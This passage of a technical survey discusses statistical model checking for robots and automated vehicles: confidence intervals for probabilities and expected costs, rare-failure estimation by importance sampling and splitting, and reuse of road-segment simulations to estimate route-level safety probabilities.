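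Budde and colleagues call Chen's adaptive method, SMC Storm's default, "empirically sound", because its coverage never fell below the stated level in their calculations or in Chen's own tests. But there is no proof of this for p near 0.5, and only a one-sided version has been proved for p away from 0.5. The estimate of 0.499 for the assembly robot's faulty software falls in the unproven range. A serious error is unlikely there, since the related formula in SCAN requires almost as many runs as Okamoto's bound when p is near 0.5. The method's main drawback is the number of runs it needs. At 90% confidence and an error of 0.05, a precalculated Clopper-Pearson interval needs 290 runs whatever p is, and Chen's method needs more than that for many values of p.

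For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval in both settings, with the number of runs calculated in advance if the user fixes the precision. They changed MODES, a checker that some of them develop, to work this way. In the extended online version of the survey, the table still lists Wilson's interval with continuity correction for the new MODES, although the text gives Clopper-Pearson. According to a footnote, version 3.1.273, used in the experiments, defaulted to the corrected Wilson interval, and version 3.1.281 switched to Clopper-Pearson. The table in the published version is correct.

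The survey describes default methods, but some tools offer others. MODES, for example, lets users set their own order of preference. For five of the tools, including PRISM 4.8.1 and UPPAAL 5.0.0, Budde and colleagues tested a current version or consulted its documentation. For the other six, including SMC Storm, they relied on published descriptions, so newer versions may differ. An engineer who is unsure about a tool can fix the number of runs, read off the number of successes and calculate the Clopper-Pearson interval separately.

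### When one run in a thousand carries all the cost

Some requirements concern an average, such as the energy a robot uses per delivery or the damage it causes. The model-checking term for this average is "expected reward", even when the quantity is something to minimize. Each run then produces an amount instead of a 0 or 1, and the textbook 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

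Budde and colleagues give an example in which this interval fails badly. Adapted to a robot, their example has one run in 1,000 causing 1,000 euros of damage and all other runs causing none, so the expected damage is 1 euro per run. In a campaign of 500 runs, the probability of seeing no damage is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. The average and the standard error are then both zero, so the tool reports an expected damage of exactly 0 euros, with no margin of error. If one to four runs cause damage, the interval contains the true value of 1 euro. The coverage is therefore 39%, as Budde and colleagues also found by simulation.

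A sound interval has to allow for outcomes that have not occurred yet. If the engineer knows that one run cannot cause more than 1,000 euros of damage, Hoeffding's inequality, the general form of Okamoto's bound, gives an interval from 0 to 61 euros for the average damage per run after 500 runs without damage. The interval is wide because 500 runs provide little information about an event that happens once in 1,000. Without a limit on the damage, no method can guarantee a useful upper bound, since an even rarer and more expensive accident could always raise the average.

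For runs with a fixed maximum number of steps, multiplying that number by the highest possible reward per step gives a limit. For runs of unlimited length, Budde and colleagues prove that a valid limit exists for every finite Markov chain, but it is far too large to be practical even for a five-state model. By default, MODES therefore reports only a lower bound on the expected reward for unlimited runs. That is useful when the reward measures something desirable, such as completed deliveries, but engineers need an upper bound when it measures damage.

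To see how often the textbook methods fail on realistic models, Budde and colleagues tested 44 cases from a standard benchmark collection. They repeated each analysis 5,000 times at 95% confidence, with 1,000 runs per analysis for the methods that fix the number of runs:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Cases clearly below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (textbook) interval | 94.6% | 90.8% | 10 |
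| Student's t | 94.7% | 90.2% | 9 |
| Chow-Robbins | 93.7% | 72.3% | 16 |

The sound methods covered the true value almost every time, but their intervals were often very wide. In one model of a wireless network, the expected cost is about 35,900. The normal interval extended about 6,500 to either side of the estimate, while Hoeffding's extended 3.9 million. For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of costs at once, but its interval still had a half-width of 2.0 million. A follow-up paper, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), uses the same inequality for quantities other than averages.

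### When an approximate interval is good enough

A sound interval for an average can be too wide to use, and an approximate one may be the only informative option. An engineer who accepts an approximate interval should at least check whether a rare but severe outcome could be missing from the runs.

For probabilities, Brown and colleagues also prefer approximate intervals. They want coverage close to 95% for most values of p, even if it is sometimes a little lower. They therefore call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and reject it for practical use unless someone insists on guaranteed coverage. For 40 runs or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or a similar Bayesian one. For more runs, they suggest a simpler formula by Agresti and Coull, which at 95% confidence amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and applying Wald's formula.

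An approximation saves proportionally more when there are fewer runs. For 188 successes in 200 runs, Wilson's interval goes from 0.898 to 0.965 and Clopper-Pearson's from 0.898 to 0.969, so Wilson's is about 5% shorter. For a maximum error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Wald's formula needs up to 9,604 runs and Clopper-Pearson 9,701, a difference of 1%. Clopper-Pearson's guarantee therefore adds relatively few runs in simulation. On real hardware, where there may be only 20 or 30 trials, the saving is larger and Wilson's interval is a reasonable choice.

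A shortfall of one or two points rarely matters when comparing two controllers that perform very differently, and the simulator's inaccuracies may well be a bigger source of error. It matters more when a machine has to pass a threshold. For the same 188 successes, Wald's interval goes from 0.907 to 0.973, which would show that p is at least 0.9. The other two intervals start below 0.9, so they don't support that conclusion. Under Wald's formula, 187 successes in 200 runs are enough to pass, and a machine with p = 0.9 achieves this 5.7% of the time, although the intended error rate on that side is 2.5%. Under the other two formulas, the machine needs 189 successes, which happens 1.7% of the time. If a company tests every new software version this way, more than three times as many borderline versions will pass under Wald's formula as under the other two.

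## A motorway lane change: estimating failures too rare to simulate directly

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) simulated a car changing lanes on a motorway and checked it against four traffic rules. The car broke one rule about once in 20,000 runs, so most batches of a few thousand ordinary runs would contain no violation of it. Their method concentrates simulation on runs that come close to a violation and corrects the estimate to account for this.

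### What plain simulation costs

For rare failures, the failure probability q = 1 − p is easier to work with. An estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless when q is one in a million, so the error has to be measured relative to q.

The result of a single run, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance q(1 − q). The share of failures in n independent runs therefore has variance q(1 − q)/n. The relative error r is the standard deviation of this share divided by q:

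r = √((1 − q) / (q·n))

Solving for the number of runs gives

n = (1 − q) / (q·r²)

With q at one in a million and r at 10%, this is about 100 million runs, of which about 100 fail. Since r is one standard deviation, the estimate misses q by more than 10% in about a third of campaigns. Staying within 10% of q in 95% of campaigns takes about 384 million runs.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a better analysis of the same runs would not help. If n is much smaller than 1/q, the estimate will almost certainly have a large relative error, usually because it is zero.

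In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 simulated runs of a commercial truck's planning software. At that pace, 100 million runs would take about 150 years.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling changes the scenario distribution so that failures occur more often, then weights each run to correct for the change. The weight is the likelihood ratio, the run's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate of q is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

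Suppose each run consists of three detector readings, and the car collides if the detector misses a stopped vehicle at all three. If each miss has probability 0.01, independently of the others, the collision probability q is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the engineer raises the probability of a miss to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a collision. Each collision then gets the weight (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, and an eighth of that is one in a million, which equals q. Estimating q with a relative error of 10% now takes 700 runs instead of 100 million.

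This worked because the engineer knew how the car fails. Suppose the detector also has a 0.02 probability of reporting a non-existent ("ghost") obstacle at each reading, and the car collides if this happens three times in a row. The true q is now about nine in a million. An engineer who doesn't know about ghost obstacles leaves their probability at 0.02. The 700 runs then have a 99.4% chance of containing no ghost collisions. In that case the estimate is near one in a million, with an apparent relative error of about 10%.

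The estimate is still unbiased, meaning its average over many campaigns equals q. About one campaign in 180 contains a ghost collision, which adds 0.0014 to the estimate on average, more than a hundred times the true value. These rare overestimates balance the underestimates, but an engineer who runs a single campaign will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. A normally distributed disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 causes a failure if it is above γ or below −kγ, and the altered simulation centres the disturbance on γ. For k between 0 and 3, the true relative error grows exponentially with γ, but the error measured from the runs looks acceptable because practically none of them reaches the failure region below −kγ. For example, with γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true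 failure probability is 0.0014, but a typical set of runs would give an estimate of 0.00003.

### Copying runs that get closer to failure

Importance splitting leaves the distribution unchanged. It divides the way to failure into levels, such as ever smaller gaps to the car ahead, and copies the runs that get furthest. A copy keeps its parent's history up to the point where the parent reached the level, then continues with new random numbers. Every failing run has to pass through all the levels, so the failure probability is a product:

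q = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level before it)

Suppose there are six levels, the last being the failure, and a run that has reached one level reaches the next with probability 0.1. Then q is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With N runs per level, each factor has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1·N), or 9/N. If the levels are independent, their squared errors add up to about 54/N. For a relative error of 10%, this sum has to be 0.01, so N is 5,400 and the six levels take 32,400 runs in total, many of them only partial. Plain simulation would need about 3,000 times as many runs.

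| Failure probability | Plain simulation | Ideal splitting with levels of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 runs | 8,100 runs |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 72,900 |

(All for a relative error of 10%.)

*SCARCE* (2026) explains that the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. The last level must match the failure exactly. If it is a gap under half a metre, the product is the probability of a near miss rather than a collision.

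In the detector example, importance sampling needed far fewer runs than splitting would. But it requires a good guess about how failures happen and a way to calculate the probability of each run under both distributions. Splitting only needs a score for how close a run is to failure and a simulator that can resume from a saved state.

*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes a framework for using splitting in statistical model checking. Splitting approaches the rare property through a sequence of less rare ones, each marking a level. How well splitting works depends strongly on where the levels are, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). Innes and Ramamoorthy use adaptive splitting, which sets the levels during the simulation.

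### Four seconds on the motorway

In the scenario, the car drives in the centre lane at 20 metres per second and has a target speed of 30. A stationary obstacle blocks its lane 25 metres ahead. A slow vehicle beyond the obstacle moves into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and another merges from the right after one second. Each run lasts four seconds, divided into 40 steps.

The simulator doesn't produce realistic laser scans, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replace the car's laser-based detector with a statistical model of its errors, fitted to 65,500 entries from a public driving dataset. Given an obstacle's position, size and visibility, the model randomly samples whether the detector misses it and, if not, how far off the reported position is. The car's tracking and control software then uses these readings. Detection errors are the only source of randomness, since the starting positions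 and the other vehicles' behaviour are fixed.

The four rules come from earlier work that translated the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic:

- keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead
- do not brake unnecessarily
- do not hold up traffic
- do not drive faster than the traffic to the left, with some exceptions

In simplified form, the first rule is

always( another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and not once[0,c] (it cut in) ⇒ the distance is safe )

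"Once" is the past-time version of "eventually", so the car has c seconds to restore the distance after another vehicle cuts in. The "always" has no time limit, but each run lasts only four seconds, so the estimates are probabilities of a violation within that time.

### Scoring unfinished runs

The score is the robustness, which is negative when a run breaks the rule. The program works as follows:

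1. Simulate 250 complete runs and calculate their robustness.
2. Set the next level so that the 25 safest runs fail to get below it, and discard them.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy keeps the survivor's history up to the moment its robustness first fell below the level, and the program simulates the rest anew.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

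If every stage discards exactly 25 runs, 90% survive each time. After M stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.9^M times the share of the final 250 runs that break the rule.

Step 3 requires the robustness of every run at every moment. The earlier car had gaps of 9, 7, 6, 5.5 and 8 metres and the requirement "always above 5", so its robustness after each reading is 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the level is 1.5, the run first falls below it at the third reading, so a copy keeps the first three readings and is simulated afresh from there.

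The monitor keeps a table of the robustness of each part of the formula at each step. When a new reading arrives, it updates the table from the stored values instead of recalculating everything from the beginning. A copied run starts with its parent's table and history.

The method relies on each rule beginning with "always" and otherwise referring only to the present and the past. As a run gets longer, its robustness can then fall but never rise, so a copy that starts below a level stays below it. This is not true of a rule such as "eventually reach the left lane", where an unfinished run can have negative robustness and still succeed.

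### How good the estimates were

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with plain simulation and two kinds of importance sampling. One importance sampler used a fixed distribution in which the detector misses half of all obstacles. The other used the cross-entropy method to learn its distribution in ten stages. At each stage, it simulated 250 runs and trained a neural network to make the least robust tenth more likely. They used 100,000 plain runs as a reference.

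| Rule | Reference | Splitting | 250 plain runs | Fixed importance sampling | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.012 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Holding up traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Faster than left lane | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

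(Estimated probabilities of breaking the rule, averaged over five repetitions except for the reference.)

The fixed importance sampler underestimated the probabilities by a factor of 70,000 or more. Its weights are products over all 40 steps, which quickly become tiny. If the real detector misses an obstacle at 10% of readings and the altered one at 50%, a typical altered run has 20 misses and a weight of (0.1/0.5)²⁰ × (0.9/0.5)²⁰, or about one in a billion. The weights average 1 only because of runs with very few misses, which almost never occur in a few hundred altered runs.

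The learned distribution failed differently. For the third rule, it produced more violations with each stage, but the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that it had narrowed to a small set of very unlikely failures. For the fourth rule, it stopped making progress at about the sixth stage and never produced a violation.

Splitting was clearly better than both importance samplers, but its advantage over plain simulation is doubtful. Innes and Ramamoorthy write that their method gives better estimates in fewer simulations, but they don't report how many runs splitting used. Each stage multiplies the probability by about 0.9, so reaching 0.0091 takes about 45 stages. With 250 initial runs and 25 new ones per stage, splitting would have used roughly 1,400 full or partial runs, compared with 250 for plain simulation.

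The table below compares splitting's spread over the repetitions, as a share of the reference value, with the relative error that plain simulation would have with equally many runs:

| Rule | Runs used by splitting (approx.) | Spread of splitting | Relative error of plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 1,400 | 68% | 28% |
| Unnecessary braking | 1,700 | 105% | 54% |
| Holding up traffic | 1,600 | 94% | 42% |

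Plain simulation would have been more precise for all three rules, even if a partial run takes only half as much computation as a full one. An ideal ladder with these settings would have an error of about 15%. The real ladder's error was much larger, although five repetitions give only a rough measure of the spread. One likely reason is that copies share much of their history and so are not independent. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the comparison is difficult and plan to repeat it with equal computing effort.

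Violations are really rare only for the fourth rule. Splitting would need roughly 2,600 runs to get down to the reference value, and the same number of plain simulation runs would have only a 12% chance of producing at least one violation. Splitting did find violations, but its estimate of their probability was about seven times the reference value. The reference is itself uncertain because it rests on about five violations. Its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval goes from about 0.000016 to 0.00012, so the overestimate could be anywhere from threefold to twentyfold.

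The published standard deviation for this rule, 0.0018, cannot be right, because five non-negative estimates that average 0.00035 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.0008. The zeros for plain simulation are also surprising. If the third rule's violation probability is 0.0036, five sets of 250 runs would all be free of violations only about 1% of the time.

The method was also sensitive to the number of runs discarded at each stage. For the fourth rule, discarding too few or too many often led to "extinction", a stage at which all runs have the same robustness, so none is left to copy. Such ties arise easily when robustness is a minimum, because copies get the same score if their worst moment lies in the part of the run they share.

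### What unbiasedness leaves open

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that adaptive splitting is unbiased for any score, any number of runs and any number of discards. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise but leaves its average correct.

The proof holds only if the program discards all runs tied at the level and counts them all in the estimate. In a test problem with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a version that always discarded one run returned 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 85 times too low. Innes and Ramamoorthy's published algorithm discards all tied runs.

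Unbiasedness gives some protection against overestimates. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is never negative and equals q on average exceeds 20 times q at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on q with 95% confidence. But a safety claim needs an upper bound, and unbiasedness doesn't provide one, because an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in almost every campaign.

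The usual confidence intervals for splitting are not sound because they are asymptotic, which means that their coverage is only guaranteed to approach the stated level as the number of runs grows. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples.

Arief and colleagues aim for an upper bound on the failure probability instead. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains all failures, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. If the region is too large, the result is too cautious but still valid. Their proof that the region misses no failures assumes, roughly, that increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for some disturbances, but a larger position error, for example, might make a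 car brake earlier and avoid a crash.

### When a failure lies off the ladder

Bréhier and colleagues also study a case with two routes to failure, where the score favours one of them. In their example, a particle moves at random in a landscape with two valleys, and the rare event is a crossing from one valley to the other through either an upper or a lower channel. They repeated the splitting procedure six million times, with 100 runs in each repetition.

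When the score was the distance from the starting valley, the runs used both channels about equally often, and the average estimate was 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹. When the score was the horizontal position, about 99% of the repetitions that found a crossing used only the lower channel, and their estimates averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. One in 2,500 used only the upper channel, and these estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 2,000 times too high. The average over all repetitions was about right, at 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹, but few engineers will repeat a whole campaign thousands of times.

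In a lane change, the equivalent would be a car that keeps a comfortable distance until its detector suddenly loses the vehicle ahead. Until then, its robustness is high. The program therefore mostly copies runs that drift slowly towards a violation and seldom explores the sudden failure.

A practical check is to repeat the estimate with different scores and numbers of runs. These choices don't change the estimate's average, so a clear disagreement means there are too few repetitions. Bréhier and colleagues recommend continuing at least until the intervals overlap. In a harder version of the two-channel problem, the intervals still did not overlap after six million repetitions. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are enough repetitions, because all the scores may miss the same route.

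Subset simulation, a form of splitting that is common in engineering, has the same weakness. It searches over scenario parameters and creates new scenarios by making small random changes to the most dangerous ones so far. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the search can get trapped in one failure region, so they choose the levels to keep samples in several directions. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, practitioners already use subset simulation but find it difficult when scenarios have many parameters.

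### Trucks and urban traffic

Warner and colleagues looked for failures of the commercial truck planner when another vehicle cuts in front of it. They added random errors to the vehicle's perceived position. None of 2,000 plain runs produced a collision, so the zero-failure bound puts the collision probability below about 0.15%. They then trained two search programs on 1,000 runs each. One used reinforcement learning and caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs. The other learned to generate dangerous error patterns and caused a collision in only 3.1%, but its patterns were far more likely under the assumed error distribution, and its collisions were more varied.

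Neither percentage estimates q. Although the paper's title mentions importance sampling, Warner and colleagues don't weight the collisions to obtain a failure probability. The searches do help with repairs. Of the nine collisions the second program found, the researchers classed five as planner failures and four as unavoidable by the time the truck could react.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, do use weights, and they avoid the collapse that ruined the fixed importance sampler in the lane-change study. At each dangerous moment, their program picks the one vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test and makes its risky manoeuvres more probable. All other vehicles behave as usual, so they contribute a factor of 1 to the weight. (As printed, the probabilities of the chosen vehicle's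 manoeuvres add up to 3,000 instead of 1, so the program presumably uses a different formula.)

The program estimates how risky each manoeuvre is by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It may therefore not make a manoeuvre more frequent if a human would handle it easily but the car's software would not. Liu and colleagues mix in the normal driving behaviour so that the program does not rely entirely on this model.

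*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town in 936 hours of computing. The estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The simulation also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

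At this crash rate, plain simulation would need about 33,000 miles to produce 100 crashes. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need 33 million miles. The method could therefore reduce the simulated mileage far more for such a car, but its success would also depend more on amplifying the right manoeuvres.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates agree partly because Liu and colleagues had adjusted the drivers' errors to match real crash statistics. They also gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception. In the lane-change study, by contrast, the traffic was the same in every run and only the perception errors varied.

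## Routes assembled from road segments: reusing simulations across scenarios

Every run in the lane-change study covered the same four seconds of motorway. Real trips combine many stretches of road, and each new combination normally needs its own simulations. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, a study done at the University of California, Berkeley. They simulate four kinds of road segment separately and use the stored runs to calculate the satisfaction probability p of whole routes. Of their 28 predictions, 23 came within 0.06 of a direct estimate. But none has a confidence interval, and some of the errors are too large to be due to chance.

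### Routes written as programs

The routes are programs in Scenic, a language for defining distributions over scenarios (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Scenic*). One line, for example, can place a car 20 to 40 metres ahead, with every distance in that range equally likely. A program can also run smaller scenarios one after another, "choose" one of them at random, or "shuffle" them into a random order. If a program includes conditions that a simulation must meet, Scenic rejects simulations that break them, so p refers only to the rest.

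The VerifAI toolkit (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) draws scenarios from such a program, runs them in a simulator and checks the results against a temporal logic requirement. The simulator here is MetaDrive (Li, Peng et al., 2021), which builds road networks from blocks that connect at "sockets" and gives up photorealistic images for speed. A neural network that comes with MetaDrive drives the car.

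### An earlier method for requirements without memory

In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (2023), Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues had already combined segments for simpler requirements. In their test, one car had to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind another. This requirement is memoryless because each moment passes or fails regardless of what happened before.

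They first simulated the approach to an intersection and saved the cars' positions and headings at the end. From these saved states, they then simulated a left turn, driving straight on and a right turn. The estimated p was 1.00 for the approach, 0.91 for the left turn, 0.90 for driving straight on and 0.88 for the right turn. The leading car takes each of the three continuations equally often, so the estimate for the whole route is 1.00 times their average, or 0.90. Simulating whole routes gave 0.88 and took almost four times as many simulator steps. With an obstacle before the approach, combining segments gave 0.73 and simulating whole routes gave 0.69, the latter from only 100 runs. In both cases, the difference between the two methods is within sampling error.

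Yalcinkaya and colleagues state a theorem that their method gives the same result as analysing the whole route, with the same statistical error in each segment. But errors in the segments add up. If two segments each have an estimate of 0.90 with an error of up to 0.01, the product of the estimates is 0.81 with an error of up to about 0.018. If each interval has 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 90% confidence for both together.

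The method also allows little reuse, because the runs of the left turn start from the end states of one approach, and a route with a different approach needs new runs. And it can't handle "stop at most once", because a car that stops once in each of two segments passes both but fails the route. In *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia (2024) named requirements with memory as the next step.

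### Carrying the memory across a boundary

Pomalapally and colleagues turn the requirement into an automaton, a small machine whose state records everything about the past that still matters. For "at most one near-stop", three states are nearly enough: "none so far", "one so far" and "violated". (A full version must also record whether the car is still stopped, so that it doesn't count a stop at a boundary twice.)

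The calculation then has four steps:

1. Simulate each kind of segment and store the runs.
2. Replay every stored run through the automaton from each possible state. A run with one near-stop leads from "none" to "one", and from "one" to "violated".
3. Start with probability 1 on "none" and update the probabilities segment by segment.
4. After the last segment, add up the probabilities of all states except "violated".

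The update in step 3 is

new(q′) = Σ over q of old(q) · (runs that lead from q to q′) / (all runs of the segment)

The published formula instead divides by the number of runs that lead from q to q′, which would make every fraction 1. This is presumably a misprint and not what the program does.

Suppose the route is a straight road followed by an intersection, with 1,000 runs of each. On the straight road, 800 runs have no near-stop, 150 have one and 50 have two or more. The probabilities after the first segment are therefore 0.80 for "none", 0.15 for "one" and 0.05 for "violated". The intersection runs turn out as follows:

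| Start of the intersection run | No near-stop | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (500 runs) | 300 | 170 | 30 |
| Slow (500 runs) | 200 | 230 | 70 |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 100 |

A car in state "none" is allowed one near-stop at the intersection, so it passes with probability 0.9. A car in state "one" is allowed none, so it passes with probability 0.5. The estimate for the route is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.795. Multiplying the two segments' pass rates would give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is too high because it counts cars that make one near-stop in each segment as passing.

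### Correcting for how the car arrives

The calculation so far assumes that cars arrive at the intersection fast half the time, as in the stored runs. Suppose instead that 80% of cars without a near-stop arrive fast, but only 40% of cars with one. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this difference with importance weights, as in the lane-change section. The weight of a stored run is the probability density of its starting state among cars leaving the previous segment, divided by its density in the segment's own simulations.

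For cars in state "none", a fast run gets weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a slow run 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted share of runs with at most one near-stop is (470 × 1.6 + 430 × 0.4)/1,000 = 0.924. For cars in state "one", a fast run gets weight 0.8 and a slow run 1.2, and the weighted share of runs with no near-stop is 0.48. The corrected estimate is 0.80 × 0.924 + 0.15 × 0.48 = 0.811.

Real starting states are continuous, so the program has to estimate the densities. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed state and averages the curves.

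If one segment is chosen at random, the route's p is the average over the options. If the segments are shuffled, the route's p is the average over all possible orders (six for three segments).

### Seven routes and four requirements

The experiment used seven routes made of straight road (S), intersections (X), roundabouts (O) and curves (C). Two of the four requirements are prohibitions. "2-Stop" forbids more than one near-stop, and "Tollgate" forbids driving below a low speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. The other two require an event to happen eventually. "V-Shaped" requires the car to go from fast to slow to fast, and "Sustained" requires strong steering for three consecutive steps. For these two, the program calculates the probability that the event never happens and subtracts it from 1.

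Pomalapally and colleagues compared predictions from 1,000 runs per kind of segment with 1,000 simulations of each whole route. These are the results for Tollgate:

| Route | Whole route simulated | Predicted from segments | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, X | 0.675 | 0.707 | +0.032 | 1.6 |
| S, X, S | 0.652 | 0.690 | +0.038 | 1.8 |
| S, O, C | 0.431 | 0.474 | +0.043 | 1.9 |
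| C, S, X, S | 0.567 | 0.621 | +0.054 | 2.4 |
| C, X, S, X, C | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| S, then one of C, X, O | 0.980 | 0.958 | −0.022 | 2.8 |
| S, then C, X, O in random order | 0.915 | 0.894 | −0.021 | 1.6 |

The study reports no standard errors, so the last column assumes that each prediction is as precise as 1,000 runs of the whole route. On that assumption, 12 of the 28 gaps exceed two standard errors, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about one. The largest gap is 0.116, or 5.4 standard errors, for Sustained on the shuffled route, where the prediction was 0.426 and direct simulation gave 0.310. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this gap to a mismatch between the states of cars leaving one segment and the starting states of the stored runs for the next.

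More runs did not remove the errors. For Sustained on the route S, X, the prediction was 0.038 too low in this experiment and 0.072 too low in a later one with 2,347 whole-route runs and 12,262 segment runs. The standard error of the later whole-route estimate was only about 0.01.

For the two prohibitions, the predictions were too high in nine of ten cases on the five fixed routes, which makes the car look safer than it is.

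Pomalapally and colleagues write that they reused the same runs for all routes, but the table also casts doubt on this. If the intersection case passes with probability 0.707, the prediction for "S, then one of C, X, O" can be at most (1 + 0.707 + 1)/3 = 0.90, but the table has 0.958. The two random routes must therefore rest on different segment simulations from the five fixed routes. The simulation speeds also suggest this, since 15 minutes were enough for 2,347 runs of S, X but only 49 of the random choice, which also has two segments.

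### How much time it saves

In a second experiment, whole-route simulation had 15 minutes per route, while the segment method had 15 minutes per kind of segment. Different kinds of segment can be simulated in parallel. The segment method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, because its runs are shorter. Pomalapally and colleagues report that its estimates differed from the reference values by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for whole-route simulation.

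However, each method had its own earlier result as the reference, so a method that quickly settles on a wrong value scores well. The published estimates allow a comparison with the whole-route results for both:

| Average deviation after 15 minutes | Whole-route simulation | Segment method |
|---|---|---|
| From the method's own 1,000-run result | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| From the 1,000-run whole-route result | 0.039 | 0.039 |
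| – on the five fixed routes | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| – on the two random routes | 0.089 | 0.040 |

By this measure the methods tied overall, although whole-route simulation was twice as accurate on the fixed routes. The segment method did better on the slow random routes, where as few as 20 whole-route runs finished in 15 minutes. But the small number of runs does not seem to be the only problem there. After an hour, 39 of 76 whole-route runs on the shuffled route satisfied V-Shaped, when about 25 would be expected from the 1,000-run result of 0.325. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

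When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total computing time, the results were practically tied even by the study's own measure, at 0.038 and 0.039. They conclude that the main benefit is reuse. An engineer with a single route gains little, but one with hundreds can get a rough estimate for each without simulating any of them. This is most useful early in development, when deciding which routes to examine more closely.

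### What the calculation takes for granted

The method requires a memoryless controller, whose actions depend only on the current state. A plain neural network that reads only the latest sensor data qualifies. Tracking software that averages earlier readings qualifies only if the state at the segment boundary includes its internal memory. That state must also include the positions of other vehicles if they affect what happens next.

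The road beyond a segment can also affect how a vehicle drives within it. Li and colleagues describe learning agents in MetaDrive that navigate by checkpoints about 50 metres apart. Near the end of a segment, the next checkpoint on a full route lies in the following segment, but a segment simulated alone may not have one. If the driving network receives these checkpoints as input, it might behave differently just before the boundary than it would on the full route, and weights based on the starting state can't correct for this.

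The stored runs must also cover the states in which cars arrive. If a fifth of cars reach the intersection at over 50 km/h and no stored run starts that fast, weighting can't make up for the missing runs. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore vary the starting speeds and headings, but they assume, without testing, that these overlap enough with the arrival states.

Even with good overlap, the density estimates are guaranteed to approach the true densities only as the number of runs grows. They become less reliable when the state has many dimensions or few runs end in a given automaton state. In the example above, only 150 runs are available to estimate how cars with one near-stop arrive. An STL requirement with a ten-second deadline, checked ten times a second, may need about 100 automaton states, which leaves very few runs for some of them.

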